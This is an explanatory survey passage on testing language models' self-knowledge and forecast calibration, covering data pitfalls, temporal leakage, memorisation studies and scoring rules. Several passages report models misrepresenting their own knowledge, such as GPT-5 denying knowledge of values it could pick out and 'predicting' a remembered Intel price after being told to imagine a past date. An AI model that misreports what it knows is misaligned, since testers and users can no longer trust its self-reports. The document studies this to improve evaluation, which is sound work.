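|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Prediction markets and datasets | No | Forecasting |
| PriceSeer | Share prices | No | Forecasting |
| FutureX | Upcoming events and announcements | No | Forecasting |
| Daily Oracle | Past news, worded as forecasts | Yes | Forecasting |
| OKBench | Daily news | Yes | Knowledge of recent events |
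| LiveBench | Recent competitions, papers and news | Yes | General ability |
| Uncheatable Eval | New text | Yes, the text is already published | Prediction of text |

None of these was designed to test metacognition, and there appears to be no published metacognition test built directly on live prices or temperatures. ForecastBench comes closest, because it collects probabilities. But one of its standard prompts requires the model to give a number "UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES", and if a forecast on a dataset question is missing, Karger and colleagues fill in 0.5. This is a sensible way to compare forecasters, but it gives the same score to a model that fails to answer, one that declines because it lacks data, and one that carefully arrives at 50%. A test of self-knowledge could reuse ForecastBench's data sources, but would have to let the model abstain or look something up.

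### Splits, closed markets and missing readings

A tester can still get the wrong answer from a published number by reading it carelessly, most dramatically when shares have split. In a 2-for-1 split, each shareholder gets two shares for each one they held, and the share price roughly halves. Data providers usually then divide all earlier prices by two so that their charts don't show a crash. Dell lists a market price of $163.00 for 25 July 1997, the date of one such split, but its adjusted record, which accounts for that split and three more, lists the same price as $10.19.

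If a tester had asked whether Dell would close above 100 dollars that day and looked up the answer years later in the adjusted record, the tester would have marked a correct "yes" as wrong. Comparing raw prices from before and after the split would also cause an error. If the share had closed at 83 dollars after the split, a program would record a fall of almost half, although a shareholder now had two shares worth 166 dollars together. ForecastBench's share questions account for splits and use the final closing price for a company that leaves the exchange.

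Exchanges also close at weekends and on holidays. ForecastBench's Abbeville forecasts were due on Sunday 21 July 2024, and the earliest resolution date was the following Sunday. Those dates work for a temperature but not for a share, which has no closing price on a Sunday. Christmas Day 2026 is a Friday, so a program that sends a question every Wednesday about whether a share will close higher on Friday will fail that week unless the tester has planned for the holiday.

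If the market is closed on the resolution date, moving the date forward to the next trading day is safer than using the previous trading day's price. The previous price may already exist when the program asks the question, which would defeat the purpose of a live test. For example, if the program asks on Thursday evening, after trading has ended, for the price on Christmas Day, the answer would be Thursday's close.

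Time zones can cause the same kind of leak. The New York Stock Exchange closes at 4 p.m., which in winter is 6 a.m. the next day in Tokyo. A tester in Tokyo who asks on Friday morning about "Thursday's close" may be asking about a price that is already public. FutureX states the time zone in its questions. Its deadline for the New Mexico question was midnight at the start of 21 August in GMT+8, which was 10 a.m. on 20 August in New Mexico.

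Weather records can have missing values. On the morning of 16 September 2025, DBnomics already had an entry for that day at Abbeville, but its value was "NA" (not available). A program that doesn't check for this might read it as 0°C. Stations also break down, sometimes for days.

Even a working weather station may have more than one official-looking temperature for the same day. Brown (2026), in *Nuances in the Calculations of Daily Temperature Market Values*, warns people who bet on temperatures that the US National Weather Service's online time series won't always match the high or low in its official daily climate report. For example, hourly readings can miss a peak that falls between them. The tester therefore has to name the exact record as well as the station. Accrue's betting question *Highest temperature in Paris on March 4?* is a good example because it specifies the station at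 Charles de Gaulle Airport, the website and the unit, and is settled only once the day's data are final.

Revisions are rare for share prices and more common for company accounts and economic statistics. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer hold the original figures, so a tester who looks up an old value today may get a number nobody had at the time. Murphy points out that limiting a data tool to dates before the forecast doesn't solve this, because the tool may still return the revised value for an earlier date. The tester needs a copy of the data saved at the time.

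A rule for share prices that handles these problems might read:

> The starting price is the last official closing price on the named exchange before the question is sent. The final price is the official closing price on the resolution date, in the exchange's local time, or on the next trading day if the exchange is closed. Both prices are adjusted for splits but not for dividends. The answer is "yes" if the final price is higher and "no" if it is equal or lower. If the share leaves the exchange after the question is sent, its last closing price is the final price. The tester saves both prices from the named provider two days after the final session and ignores later corrections.

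For temperatures, the rule can be shorter:

> The answer is the daily mean temperature in degrees Celsius for the named station and local date, as listed in the named record seven days later. Later corrections do not count. If the value is still missing then, the tester drops the question for every model.

The seven days give the weather service time to fill gaps and correct obvious errors. However, dropping questions can bias the results. If storms knock out stations, the missing days will tend to be the unusual ones, on which an overconfident model would have done worst. The tester should therefore publish the number of dropped questions, with their stations and dates.

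## Making sure the answer is not already known

Testing a model on past events is quicker than waiting for live questions to resolve, because archives already hold decades of closing prices and temperatures. A tester can pick a day in 2019, tell the model to answer as if it were that day, and score the answer at once. Investors call this a backtest and use it to try out trading rules on old data. It works for a fixed formula, but a language model may have read about the outcome during training. This is an example of temporal leakage, which is any route by which information from after the forecast date reaches the model.

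### Recall of old prices and economic figures

OpenAI's GPT-4o can often give the level of the stock market on a particular day decades ago. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked it for the closing value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, on 8,488 trading days between January 1990 and September 2023. Given only the date, it had an average error of 0.61%, compared with 16.87% for days after its stated cutoff of October 2023. Its monthly unemployment figures were off by 0.03 percentage points before the cutoff and 0.26 after.

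GPT-4o recalled the prices of individual shares less consistently. Its average error for month-end prices was 0.37% for Meta but 36% for Apple. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest that older prices are diluted in the training data, which would affect Apple more because its price record is much longer than Meta's. Stock splits may also contribute. GPT-4o's Apple prices were 35% too low on average, as they would be if it had recalled split-adjusted prices and the researchers had compared them with unadjusted ones.

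The prompt also required a confidence rating between 0 and 100. If GPT-4o could tell which values it remembered, its confidence should have been lower where its error was larger. This was true for Microsoft's share price, where the correlation between confidence and error was −0.65. For the S&P 500 the correlation was only −0.14, but nearly all of those errors were so small that there was little reason for confidence to vary with them.

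Small errors do not always indicate recall. When the researchers put the previous two days' closing values in the prompt, the average error for the S&P 500 was 0.50% before the cutoff and 0.64% after it. A model can get that close by repeating the previous day's value. Recall shows only in the direction of the change, which GPT-4o got right on 81% of days before the cutoff and 54% after it.

Removing names and dates from old data does not reliably stop a model from recognizing it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, places, numbers and dates from transcripts of companies' calls with investors. GPT-4o correctly identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from one of these transcripts. It also identified each of seven large technology firms in more than 85% of that firm's calls.

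### How FinDendro compares knowledge with claims

GPT-4o's answers show that models remember old figures, but not whether models can tell that they remember them. Qian and colleagues built FinDendro to measure both on the same facts. This is the test on which GPT-5 denied knowing many values it could pick out. It contains 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026: 1,353 monthly figures such as inflation and the oil price, 540 month-end share prices of large companies, and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate (raised, lowered or unchanged). The right answer is always the value as first published, with later adjustments for stock splits undone.

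Each fact appears in four separate prompts. For US inflation in June 2023, which was 3.0%, they are:

| Prompt | What the model has to do | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Give the inflation rate for June 2023 | 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2%, 3.4% |
| Recall | Recall the rate from memory | Each value twice, once as known and once as a guess |
| Predict | Predict the rate for June 2023 | Each value twice, once as already known and once as a prediction |
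| Dated prediction | Assume that today is 31 May 2023 and predict the rate | As for Predict |

The four values are spaced about one typical monthly change apart. The true value is equally likely to be the lowest, the highest or either of the two in between, so a model gains nothing by always choosing a middle value.

The persistence baseline would still pick the right option for 47% of the numerical facts, so Qian and colleagues leave those out when they measure knowledge. That leaves 1,007 numerical facts. The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78% of months, so they average the accuracy over the three outcomes, and a model that always answers "unchanged" scores one third. Chance for the whole set of 1,340 controlled facts is then

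$$\frac{1007\times\frac14 + 333\times\frac13}{1340}\approx 0.27.$$

The results for five of the models were:

| Model | Right on the value prompt | Claims to know | Right when it claims to know | Right when it denies knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
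| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5's 76% and 38% are not quite comparable, because the 76% covers only the 1,340 controlled facts, while the 38% covers all 2,226. Judging from other figures in the study, GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the controlled facts, which is still far below 76%.

The last two columns are closer to measuring self-knowledge, but part of the difference between them comes from dates. GPT-5 knows little about 2025 and claims to know nothing about it, so denying knowledge of everything after a certain month would produce a difference by itself. Qian and colleagues therefore also compared claimed and denied facts from the same period. GPT-5's difference shrank from 34 points to 18, while GPT-4o's was 39. By this measure, GPT-4o had better self-knowledge, though it knew much less.

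The mismatch was largest for share prices, where GPT-5 chose the right value 59% of the time and claimed to know it 5% of the time. Some of this gap may arise because the model took "know" to mean knowing the exact price. Intel, for example, closed at $55.51 at the end of January 2021. If the options are four dollars apart, a model that only remembers a price in the mid-fifties will choose $55.51, and it can fairly deny knowing the price to the cent. The 5% is therefore ambiguous evidence about self-knowledge. A rough memory of the price is still enough to spoil the forecast in a backtest.

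People who run backtests usually use only dates after the model's stated training cutoff, drop whatever the model claims to know, or tell it to answer as if it were a past date. Qian and colleagues tested all three safeguards.

### Finding where a model's knowledge ends

Qian and colleagues checked the stated cutoffs by estimating each model's measured knowledge boundary, the date after which its accuracy on dated facts falls towards chance. In FinDendro, this boundary is the last quarter in which the model's accuracy stays above halfway between chance and its accuracy for 2015–2020.

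GPT-5's boundary fell in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff of September 2024. Llama-3.3-70B's boundary fell in the second quarter of 2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023. It claimed to know values for dates up to early 2023, seven quarters past its boundary.

Pęzik and colleagues located boundaries with news instead of financial data. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news stories published since 2021, and kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered before the event. One question was who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They then sorted a model's scores by date and ran an algorithm that finds where the average changes abruptly.

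A model's knowledge can drop off at more than one date, in which case a single cutoff date can't describe it. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the developer may have trained the model in stages, with less material about the later period.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Boundary for news | Boundary for financial facts |
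|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sep 2024 | Oct 2024 | – | Jul–Sep 2024 |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Jan–Mar 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb and Sep 2023 | Apr–Jun 2021 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023 and Dec 2024 | – |

Asking a model for its knowledge cutoff is a poor way to find it. GPT-OSS-120B gave a date two years before its measured boundary and almost three years before its stated cutoff.

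The boundary also depends on the subject. Llama-3.3-70B's knowledge of the news extended about two years later than its knowledge of financial figures. This may be because news is repeated more often. An average of ten outlets had reported each news story, while few pages mention a given company's closing price for a given month. A tester asking about share prices should therefore measure the boundary with share prices.

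Even then, a model may know some facts from after the boundary. If it got 85% of the 2015–2020 facts right, the halfway point is 56%, so its accuracy could still be 50% past the boundary. GPT-5 got 33% of the facts after its boundary right on the value prompt and 39% on the dated prediction. With 231 facts and a chance level of 27%, luck alone would very rarely produce 39%.

Leftover knowledge could explain this, but so could trends. Suppose an interest rate was 4.8% in September and falls by 0.2 points every month, and the answer options are 0.2 points apart. Repeating the previous month's value gives the wrong answer every time, so the control keeps all of these facts. A model that remembers September's rate and knows that rates are falling can still work out that November's rate should be 4.4%. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their control removes only the simplest strategy for guessing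 from earlier values.

A few facts can also reach a model after its main training. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it answered that there was no record of a meeting. When they told it that its knowledge ran to November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, which is after its stated cutoff. This may have been a guess, since by October the press was already discussing a visit. The system prompt of Anthropic's Claude chat service is a clearer case. It reportedly included who had become president in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a few months between the stated cutoff and the first question.

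### Dropping what the model claims to know

Another safeguard is to ask the model about each fact first and keep only those it denies knowing. With GPT-5, this kept 46% of the controlled facts from before its boundary. The model still got 75% of those right, compared with 33% after the boundary, so the filter removed very little of the leakage.

The filter worked better for Llama-3.3-70B, which got 31% of the remaining facts right, close to chance, but only 22% of the facts remained. The method is least reliable for models like GPT-5, which have memorized many facts but report knowing few of them.

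### Telling the model that it is a past date

Without a date in the prompt, GPT-5 labelled 39% of its predictions as outcomes it already knew. When the prompt gave a date just before the month in question, that share fell to 1%, but accuracy barely changed, going from 76% to 75%. In one case, with the date set to 31 December 2020, GPT-5 said it did not know Intel's closing price for the next month and "predicted" $55.51, which a backtest would have counted as a highly accurate forecast.

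Llama-3.3-70B's claims to know fell from 63% to zero, again with no change in accuracy, while DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 37% to 46%. A tester who treats these claims as a measure of self-knowledge would conclude that one sentence in the prompt had greatly changed it, although the models could answer just as many questions as before.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in each quarter had exceeded 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of the quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of those after. For quarters after its actual training cutoff, it was right 40% of the time, though there were only about six of them.

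Forbidding a model to use later information can change its predictions. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, asked three models from 2024 to imagine an earlier date and predict the share prices of seven technology companies one year ahead. They kept only prices that the model could recall when asked directly, and counted a prediction as leaked if it came within 3% of the true price. GPT-4o's leak rate fell from 87% when the prompt only set the date to 7% when it also forbade the use of later information. The same change reduced Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate from 36% to 6%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only from 87% to 44%.

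A rate of 7% may not indicate any leakage. If a share's price over a year has a standard deviation of 35%, a good forecaster with no knowledge of the outcome would come within 3% of the actual price about 7% of the time.

But GPT-4o seems to have avoided the true price by making predictions that were far off. The average gap between its predictions and those of professional analysts grew from $72 to $491, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's grew only from $78 to $85.

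This fits with the FinDendro results, since setting a date alone left most of GPT-4o's recall intact in both studies. The ban reduced it sharply. So did asking GPT-4o to reason step by step or to check its first answer for later information, each of which cut its rate of leaked share prices to 5%. FinDendro used none of these prompts. It also makes the model choose from four values, so the model can't give an absurd number.

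The ban was much less effective for questions that weren't about share prices. Liu and colleagues also asked for the exact dates of accidents, elections and other events that nobody could have dated in advance. When the imagined date was one week before the event, GPT-4o still gave the true date, despite the ban, for 38% of the events it remembered, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so for 98%. This may be partly due to the wording, because asking when a ship "ran aground" implies that the accident has already happened.

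Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that prompting a model to act as if it doesn't know the outcome can't make a backtest valid, even when the model's accuracy falls. The answers alone don't show whether the model was right through skill or memory, or whether it was wrong by mistake or because it remembered the outcome but answered as if it didn't.

### How much leakage adds to a score

Leakage can make a model that is guessing look like an expert. In *LEAF*, Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026) gave two models price histories and asked whether each share would rise, fall or stay about the same. One set of dates ran from January 2023 to June 2024, before the models' training ended, and the other from October 2025 to April 2026. For one-day moves, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 67% of the time on the old data and 37% on the new. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

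Tan and colleagues report that old data inflated performance by 147% on average across 16 comparisons, which covered two models, two sets of answer categories and several time spans. Two extreme cases raise this average. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 8% on the new data and 68% on the old, an increase of 770%. The median increase is about 99%, so the old data roughly doubled the score in a typical comparison.

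Market conditions also differed between the two periods, and a model that usually predicts a rise does better in a rising market. This is a weaker explanation for the one-day results, because prices rise and fall from day to day even in a good year.

Comparing scores before and after a model's cutoff can also suggest leakage where there is none, because scores can fall as the model's knowledge goes out of date. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions than on the later ones.

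Zhang and Stadie suggest checking whether accuracy drops suddenly at the training cutoff, because memory of outcomes stops there while useful background knowledge should fade gradually. Another option is to compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before the test period.

Even a faint memory of the outcome can substantially improve a forecast's score. Suppose an event happened, and a model's honest forecast would have been 0.5. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.75, the Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.0625. Perfect memory would reduce it to zero, so moving halfway gives three quarters of the possible improvement. In general, moving the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way to the outcome removes a share $w(2-w)$ of the honest forecast's score.

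Using a model trained only on text from before the test period would avoid all this. Such models exist, but the ones Qian and colleagues tried are small, with at most about 1.5 billion weights. These models scored close to chance on the controlled facts from both before and after their cutoffs, so they had too little knowledge for a useful test of self-knowledge.

### Questions that give away their own answers

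Leakage can also come from the choice of questions, even if the answers were not in the model's training data. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If a tester in 2025 uses the question because it has already resolved, the answer must be no, since only her death could have resolved it before 2026.

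They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known forecasting dataset had resolved early in this way. One asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. It can resolve to "yes" at any time but can't resolve to "no" until 2036, so if it already has an answer, the answer is yes.

The same mistake is possible in a live test. Suppose a tester asks in January whether each of 100 shares will reach a certain price by December, and publishes the first results in June. Every question that has resolved by then has resolved "yes", so a model that always predicts "yes" will look perfect. The tester should score all 100 together in December, or ask about the closing price on a fixed date.

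Leaving out failed companies can also bias the test. If a tester picks shares from today's list and asks about last year, the list omits every company that collapsed in between, so the outcomes look better than a forecaster could have expected at the time. The tester can avoid this by choosing the companies before the forecast date and counting any that later fail.

### Storing the answer before the outcome exists

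The remedy for leakage through the weights is to have the model's reply on record before there is anything to leak. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the exact model version, its settings, the system prompt and any tools it can use.
2. Publish the question, the rule for reading the answer and the number of times the model may reply.
3. Send the question and store the complete reply before the outcome exists, with a timestamp from a service that the tester does not control.
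4. After resolution, fetch the value according to the published rule and save a copy of the record.

The version matters because a developer can change the model while keeping the same product name. Qian and colleagues left out one model because they could not verify which version they were querying.

Fixing the number of replies prevents a tester from running a model many times and publishing only the best reply, which would mislead readers even though its timestamp is valid. If each run has a one in ten chance of looking impressive by luck, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten runs will.

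A tester who needs to keep the questions private can instead publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code computed from its contents. Changing a single character in the file produces a different code. When the tester later releases the file, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the file is unchanged.

The tester does not need to know when a model's training ended if the model's forecast of Friday's price is timestamped before Friday. A question about last month's price, however, requires a model that was released before the date of that price and cannot search the web.

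A share in an imaginary company closes at $80.00 in New York at 21:00 UTC on Wednesday 9 December 2026. At 21:30 the tester publishes the question of whether the share will close higher on Friday, and at 21:40 the model replies with a probability of 0.52. The reply is on record more than 47 hours before Friday's close.

On Sunday the tester finds that the share closed at $40.60 on Friday. The company split its shares 2-for-1 on Friday morning, which explains the apparent crash. Adjusted for the split, Wednesday's close was $40.00, so the answer is "yes" and the Brier score is (0.52 − 1)² = 0.23.

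If the tester also asks for the price itself, an unusually small error is a reason to check the procedure. In LEAF's live data, using a large company's last share price as the forecast for three days later gave an average error of 2.5%, and none of the language models tested did better. A model with an average error of 0.5% over many such questions has probably seen the answers.

For a question about a day's mean temperature, the tester should store the reply before the day begins, because much of the answer is settled before the day ends. Suppose the question is what the mean temperature at Abbeville will be on Saturday 12 December. If the first 18 hours average 7°C, the mean for the day will be 6.5°C if the last six hours average 5°C, and 7.5°C if they average 9°C. A model with access to hourly readings could therefore give a very good answer on Saturday evening with little forecasting.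 To prevent this, the tester should store the reply before 23:00 UTC on Friday, when Saturday begins in France.

The tester sends the question at noon on Wednesday, when the latest complete reading is Tuesday's 9.0°C, and the model answers 6.0°C. On 19 December, a week after the Saturday, the tester checks the official record, which gives 7.4°C. The model's error is 1.4 degrees, compared with 1.6 for repeating Tuesday's temperature and 1.9 for using the seasonal average of 5.5°C. The model has beaten both baselines, but by so little that the tester would need many more days and stations to rule out luck.

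## Asking for confidence and scoring it

A tester can use a stored forecast of 6.0°C to measure the model's error, but not to tell whether the model could estimate how large that error might be. For that, the reply must also express the model's uncertainty. There are four common ways to ask for it.

| Form of answer | Example | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to know | Do you know yesterday's mean temperature at Abbeville to within one degree? | Compare accuracy after "yes" and after "no" |
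| Probability | What is the probability that Saturday will be warmer than 9.0°C? | Brier score |
| Prediction interval | Give a range with a 90% chance of containing Saturday's mean temperature. | Coverage and interval score |
| Answer or pass | Will Saturday be warmer than 9.0°C? A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and a pass scores 0. | Total points |

Asking a model whether it knows the answer suits questions that someone could already answer. Nobody knows on Wednesday what Saturday's temperature will be, so the correct response is always "no", and the responses can't show which forecasts the model is more confident in. The question should also state how precise an answer must be to count as known. Otherwise, a model may answer "no" about a price it remembers roughly, as GPT-5 perhaps did.

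A probability can express finer degrees of doubt, but models use few of the available numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that on the usual scale from 0 to 100, a model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative confidence scores in their experiments. Models tended to give round numbers even on scales with irregular limits.

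The choice to answer or pass shows only whether the model's confidence is above some threshold. In the example above, a model that is right with probability $p$ scores an average of $p - 3(1-p)$ points by answering, so it should answer only if $p$ is above 0.75. If the prompt doesn't state the penalty, the model has to guess it, and may pass often simply because it assumes a large one.

Models do respond to such stakes. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, asked three models questions with two possible answers and warned them that one answer was high-risk. GPT-5 became less likely to give the risky answer in all three tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 did so in most cases. How often a model passes therefore depends on the stakes as well as on what it knows.

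### When "confidence" means something else

*GlassBallAI* (Loui, 2026) is a public dataset of share-price forecasts that Google's Gemini models make before the outcomes exist, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. Its developer first reported that the ECE was 0.217 and that, strangely, the most confident forecasts got the direction of the price right only about 28% of the time.

A forum user, John6666, then pointed out that the prompt described a scale running from speculation to well-supported fact, so Gemini had rated the strength of its evidence rather than its chance of being right. A company may get heavy news coverage while the odds of its next price move being up or down remain close to even, so a rating of 0.9 for evidence does not imply a 90% chance of being right. An ECE calculated from such ratings has no clear meaning. In July 2026 Loui kept the old field and added a second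 one for the probability that the predicted direction is correct.

The evidence ratings could still be useful if higher-rated forecasts were right more often. John6666 checked about 27,500 forecasts against public prices and found almost no relationship between a forecast's rating and whether it was right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong forecast, the right one has the higher rating 50.7% of the time, counting ties as half.

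The group behind the 28% figure was also mislabelled. Loui gave its confidence range as 0.8–0.9, but it was 0.9–1.0, and the group held only 114 forecasts, all from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. John6666 repeated the calculation for that group and got about 44%, possibly because the two used different starting prices or grouped the forecasts differently. Many forecasts have a confidence of exactly 0.80, so the results also depend on which group borderline values join. On 14 September 2026 Loui set these rules in advance for a test on later forecasts, with borderline values going to the lower group.

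### Rewarding honest probabilities

Even if the prompt asks for the right probability, a bad scoring rule can encourage forecasters to state one they don't believe. Statisticians call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

The simplest scoring rule, the plain distance between the stated probability and the outcome, is not proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that a share has a 70% chance of rising. Stating 0.7 gives an expected distance of 0.42 (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), while stating 1 gives 0.30, so the forecaster can expect a better score by exaggerating. The Brier score removes this incentive by squaring the distance. A model that never receives its score can't exploit a bad rule, but a developer who trained a model to minimise the plain distance would teach it to state 0 or 1 every time.

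Since a Brier score also depends on how predictable the questions were, the Brier skill score compares it with the score of a simple reference forecast:

$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{BS}}{\text{BS}_{\text{ref}}}$$

The usual reference is a forecaster who always states the base rate. If 40% of the events happen, this forecaster always states 0.4 and gets a Brier score of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A model with a Brier score of 0.18 then has a skill of 0.25, and a model with a Brier score of 0.30 has a skill of −0.25.

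If a test mixes several types of question, each type needs its own base rate. Suppose the answer is "yes" 10% of the time for half the questions and 90% of the time for the other half, which are of a different type. The overall base rate is 50%, and forecasting 50% on every question scores 0.25. A model that forecasts 10% on every question of the first type and 90% on every question of the second scores 0.09. Its skill is 0.64 measured against the overall base rate, but zero measured against the separate base rates.

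### KalshiBench and a misread prompt

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) used the skill score in KalshiBench, a test of 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people bet on events. About half the questions concerned sports or politics, and only 17 were about weather or financial markets. All 300 resolved in October or November 2025, after the latest stated cutoff of the five models. Because Nel used contracts that had already resolved, the outcomes could have leaked into a model's training data if its real cutoff was later than the stated one.

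The models were right about 64% to 69% of the time, but their expected calibration error ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. Only Claude did better than always predicting the base rate, with a Brier score of 0.227 against 0.24, and with 300 questions that difference could be luck. Nel concluded that all five models were overconfident and that extended reasoning had made GPT-5.2's calibration worse.

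However, the wording of the prompt probably explains much of the difference between models. Models had to answer "yes" or "no" and then give a number from 0 to 100 for their confidence that the answer is "yes". A model that answers "no" should therefore usually give a number below 50.

| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Published ECE | Brier skill score | Overconfidence in its own answers |
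|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 0.057 | 5 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | −0.437 | 16 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | −0.446 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | −0.407 | 9 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | −0.799 | 15 points |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once, so the number was almost certainly its confidence in its own answer, not the probability of "yes". A correct "no" with 90% confidence should get a Brier score of 0.01, but it gets 0.81 if the 90% is read as the probability of "yes".

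The last column of the table shows mean confidence minus accuracy, counting a number below 50 as confidence in "no", so that 10 becomes 90. All five models are still overconfident, but the differences are much smaller. Counted this way, GPT-5.2's ECE would be about 0.15, and its Brier score would be roughly 0.25, slightly worse than always predicting the base rate. When it was more than 90% confident, its answers were right 72% of the time. Nel's table of results by confidence level gives 34%, which is the share of those events that happened.

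Claude followed the instruction most closely, which may partly explain why it was the only model to score above the base rate. The results are also weak evidence that extended reasoning harms calibration.

A tester can avoid the problem by asking for one number, "the probability that the share closes higher on Friday", and no separate answer. The tester can also include a question with an obvious answer, such as whether Singapore's mean temperature tomorrow will be below freezing, because a reply of 99 shows that the model has misread the scale.

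### Scoring a range of temperatures

For a numerical forecast, the simplest check of a model's ranges is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside them. If a model's 90% ranges are right, their coverage should be about 90%. But a model forecasting temperatures could also get 90% coverage by giving a range from −100°C to 100°C on nine questions out of ten and a range that is sure to miss on the tenth.

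The interval score rewards narrow ranges as well as ones that contain the outcome. For a range from $l$ to $u$, it is

$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\times(\text{distance by which the value falls outside}).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the stated chance of missing, which is 0.1 for a 90% range, and lower scores are better. Each degree of width adds one point to the score, and each degree by which the true value falls outside the range adds 20.

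Suppose a day's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 12°C and a standard deviation of 4°C. The correct 90% range is then about 5.4 to 18.6°C.

| Range | Chance of containing the outcome | Score if the outcome is 16°C | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 14°C | 38% | 4 + 20 × 2 = 44 | 35.6 |
| 5.4 to 18.6°C | 90% | 13.2 | 16.5 |
| 0 to 24°C | 99.7% | 24 | 24.1 |

The factor 2/α gives the correct range the best expected score, so both overconfidence and excessive caution lose points. If a forecaster raises the top of the range by a tenth of a degree, they always lose 0.1 points for the extra width, but they avoid losing 2 points whenever the outcome is above the new top. Raising the top therefore improves the expected score if the outcome is above the new top more than 5% of the time. The same holds for lowering the bottom, so the best range leaves a 5% chance on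 each side.

The narrow range still beats the correct one on about 46% of days, because it scores only 4 whenever the temperature stays close to the average. A single day's score is therefore very weak evidence of a model's judgement.

### QuantSightBench and FermiEval

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested models' prediction intervals on 1,000 numerical questions from news stories, with resolution dates between September 2025 and January 2026. In the main test, 11 models could search about 320,000 older news articles before giving a 90% range. Every model's ranges contained the correct answer less than 90% of the time.

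| Model | Coverage of 90% ranges |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.5% |

Several of these models are newer than the ones in KalshiBench, and newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had better coverage than their predecessors. But the most recent models tested date from early 2026, so current models may do better.

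Some of the questions had answers before September 2025. One asks how many deaths officials had confirmed by October 2025 in the June crash of an Air India flight. Another asks for an annual sum of climate finance that governments had agreed on in November 2024. If such questions are common, coverage for values that were unknown is probably lower than the table's figures.

When the prompt asked for a range without naming the 90% level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 74% to 67%. If the prompt doesn't state the level, a tester can't tell whether the model is overconfident or gave a range for a lower level.

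A model that recognises a hard question should widen its range, so that coverage stays the same. Qin and Andriushchenko found that coverage, averaged over the models, was about 86% when a model searched once before answering and 65% when it searched five times, and they suggest that models search more on harder questions. If so, the models did not widen their ranges enough on those questions.

They also report that ranges were wider where the model's estimate was further from the truth, and take this as a sign that models adjust to difficulty. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they divided both the width and the error by the true value. If the true value is unexpectedly small, both numbers will be large, even if the model gives a range of the same width for every question.

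The answers ranged from single digits to billions, so Qin and Andriushchenko calculated the interval score on logarithms. An answer that falls outside the predicted range by a factor of two then adds about 14 points (20 × 0.69) to the score, whatever the answer's size. This works well for share prices, where a 5% move means the same at 10 dollars as at 1,000, but not for temperatures in Celsius, which can be zero or negative and then have no logarithm.

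Models also give overconfident ranges for questions with fixed answers. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tests small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on FermiEval. This test uses estimation problems from a school science competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the answers are powers of ten. The models' 99% ranges contained the true answer only 65% of the time on average.

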